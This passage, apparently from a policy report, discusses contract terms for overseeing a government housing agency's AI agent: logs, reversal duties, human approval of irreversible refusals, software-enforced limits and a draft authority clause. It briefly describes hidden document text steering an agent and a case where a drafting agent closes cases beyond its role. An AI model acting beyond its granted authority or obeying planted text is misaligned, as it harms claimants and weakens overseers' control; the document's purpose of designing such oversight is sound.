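The log should rank higher than its score suggests, because without a record of what the agent did, the supplier can't reverse the agent's actions and the agency can't prove who was responsible. For the housing agent, the log should come second, just ahead of notice of new tools.

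When every action is reversible, a log and a duty to reverse can together replace the clerk. They reduce the harm to 75 × 4 × 0.5 = 150 points, the same as with the clerk. An agency could reasonably let an agent rearrange appointments with only these two protections. When there are permanent losses, the log and the duty leave 435 points of harm, compared with 285 with the clerk, so the agency should keep a person in the process.

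The order of the middle three depends on how heavily a permanent loss is weighted, which is a moral judgement. If losing a home counts as three points instead of ten, the duty to reverse comes second, the log third and notice of a new tool fourth. The limit on authority stays first if the clerk does the job properly. With the original weights, the limit does less good than notice of a new tool if the clerk catches fewer than about 38% of the extra errors.

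Responsibility ranks last partly because the formula starts after the fault occurs, so it leaves out faults that the supplier's liability prevents. An agency worried mainly about its budget would also rank responsibility much higher than a family facing eviction would.

#### Approving only what cannot be undone

Reviewing all 600 weekly refusals at ten minutes each takes 100 hours a week. IMDA's framework says that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, and recommends human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions.

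Suppose households already facing eviction receive a fifth of all refusals, including a fifth of the wrongful ones, and suffer all the permanent losses. If a clerk reviews only their refusals, the work falls to 20 hours a week. The clerk still catches two thirds of the wrongful refusals in that group, which reduces the harm from 855 points to 525, or by 39%. Reviewing every refusal reduces the harm by 67% but takes five times as long. If the agency has only 20 hours of clerk time a week, it should use that time to review these households' refusals.

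Some faults cause harm too quickly for people to intervene. An agent trying to clear a backlog could send thousands of letters in an hour, before anyone had read the log. Only a limit that software enforces in advance, such as a daily cap on letters, would prevent most of that harm.

### Does ordinary law already cover this?

A lawyer might say that these terms are unnecessary because an organisation is already responsible for the tools it uses. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. US law also allows software to form a contract, as long as its action is legally attributable to the party concerned.

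The law of agency, the rules on when one person's acts bind another, helps less with software, because software isn't a legal person. It can also give surprising results for governments. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court held that people who deal with the government take the risk that an official has exceeded their authority. A hotel that accepted 40 bookings from a federal agency's software might therefore go unpaid unless an authorised official approved them afterwards. In many other countries, a hotel that reasonably relied on the bookings would have a better chance of being paid.

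The objection is largely right about people outside the contract, since the housing agency remains answerable to the families. But the Air Canada case didn't settle whether the airline could recover the money from the chatbot's supplier. Hall & Wilcox's *AI procurement in Australia* expects agentic AI to raise new questions about responsibility and liability, and notes that contracts already manage many AI risks there because the country has no comprehensive AI statute. General law also mostly provides remedies after harm has occurred. A court might award damages to a family that lost its home, but the law wouldn't have stopped the email to the landlord.

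### Would strict terms drive suppliers away?

Suppliers have warned about this throughout the GSA consultation. In its April comments, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that the March draft would shrink "the field of willing vendors" and raise prices. It objected that the clause was too broad and asked GSA to apply it only where the supplier sold AI as a priced product.

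Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that three larger companies (Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia) had other major concerns about the June draft, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles". GSA then relaxed both. For example, suppliers no longer have to pass down the foreign-control rules to models whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data.

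None of this shows how suppliers would react to limits on an agent's authority. They might welcome some limits, because a supplier whose agent can't pay more than $2,000 has less to lose from a mistake. A supplier would have a much stronger reason to refuse unlimited liability for anything an agent does outside its instructions, particularly if text hidden by a stranger caused the action. The agency should cap that liability. Small suppliers may struggle to build a protected log, so the agency could offer to store the log on its own servers.

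### Do technical limits matter more?

A family is safer with payment software that rejects large sums than with a supplier's promise not to pay them out, because the software works at the moment of the mistake and a contract usually matters only afterwards. This is the best reason to be modest about contract terms.

Some technical limits, however, are weaker than they look. IMDA distinguishes structural and rule-based controls from those in the prompt, the written instructions the model receives. If a $2,000 payment limit is only an instruction in the prompt, the model may misapply it or a hidden line in a document may contradict it, whereas a limit in the payment software works regardless of the model's output.

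Even a real restriction can miss a side effect. In another Canadian case study, a department intends an agent only to draft replies to the public. During a busy period, the agent starts closing cases because some actions in the ticketing software automatically mark a case as resolved. Some people get incomplete service, and employees have to reopen their cases. The guide's solution is to remove the agent's power to send replies or change a case's status, and to pause it automatically if it tries to do either.

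The contract determines whether anyone has to build such controls, test them and keep them after an update. As well as listing the tools the agent may use, it should set rules for outcomes, such as "no case closes without a caseworker's approval". In the Canadian example, a supplier could have complied with a list of tools and still closed the cases.

### A draft authority term

The following term would suit the housing agent, alongside the terms proposed earlier.

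> (1) The Annex lists every tool and account the Agent may use, and whether it may read or change data with each. The Agent must have its own accounts and must not be able to extend its access. (2) Unless an official named in the Annex approves, the Agent must not: (a) refuse a claim from a household facing eviction; (b) tell anyone except the claimant about a refusal; (c) pay more than $2,000 for one household in a month; (d) agree to a purchase, booking or contract; or (e) send more than 150 refusals in a day. (3) The Supplier must enforce these limits with software that the Agent cannot change, and test them after every update. (4) The System must record each action, with its time, account, tool, claim and any approval, in a log that the Agent cannot change. The Buyer owns the log and may copy it at any time. (5) The Annex gives a way to reverse each type of action. The Supplier must start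 the reversal within one working day of learning that an action was wrong. An official must approve any action for which the Annex gives no way to reverse it. (6) The Supplier must pay the Buyer's reasonable costs from any action outside the Annex or these limits, even if a document or another company's software prompted it. The yearly limit in the payment term applies. The Supplier need not pay if the Buyer's staff gave the Agent the extra access. (7) A new tool, account or permission needs the Buyer's approval under the change term.

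The monthly limit covers all payments to a household because an agent could get around a limit on single payments by splitting a large one. It will delay some legitimate payments, such as three months of arrears, until an official approves them. The daily limit on refusals leaves room for normal variation. The system refuses about 105 claims per working day before the update and 120 after it, so the limit would stop a sudden surge in refusal letters but wouldn't detect the rise after the update.

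The ban on bookings could leave a family without a room if the agent finds one at 11 pm on a Saturday when no official is on duty. The agency could pay someone to be on call, or let the agent book up to three nights by itself if the hotel allows free cancellation. If most hotels charge for late cancellation, a wrong booking might cost a few hundred dollars, which is a reasonable amount to pay to keep a family off the street.
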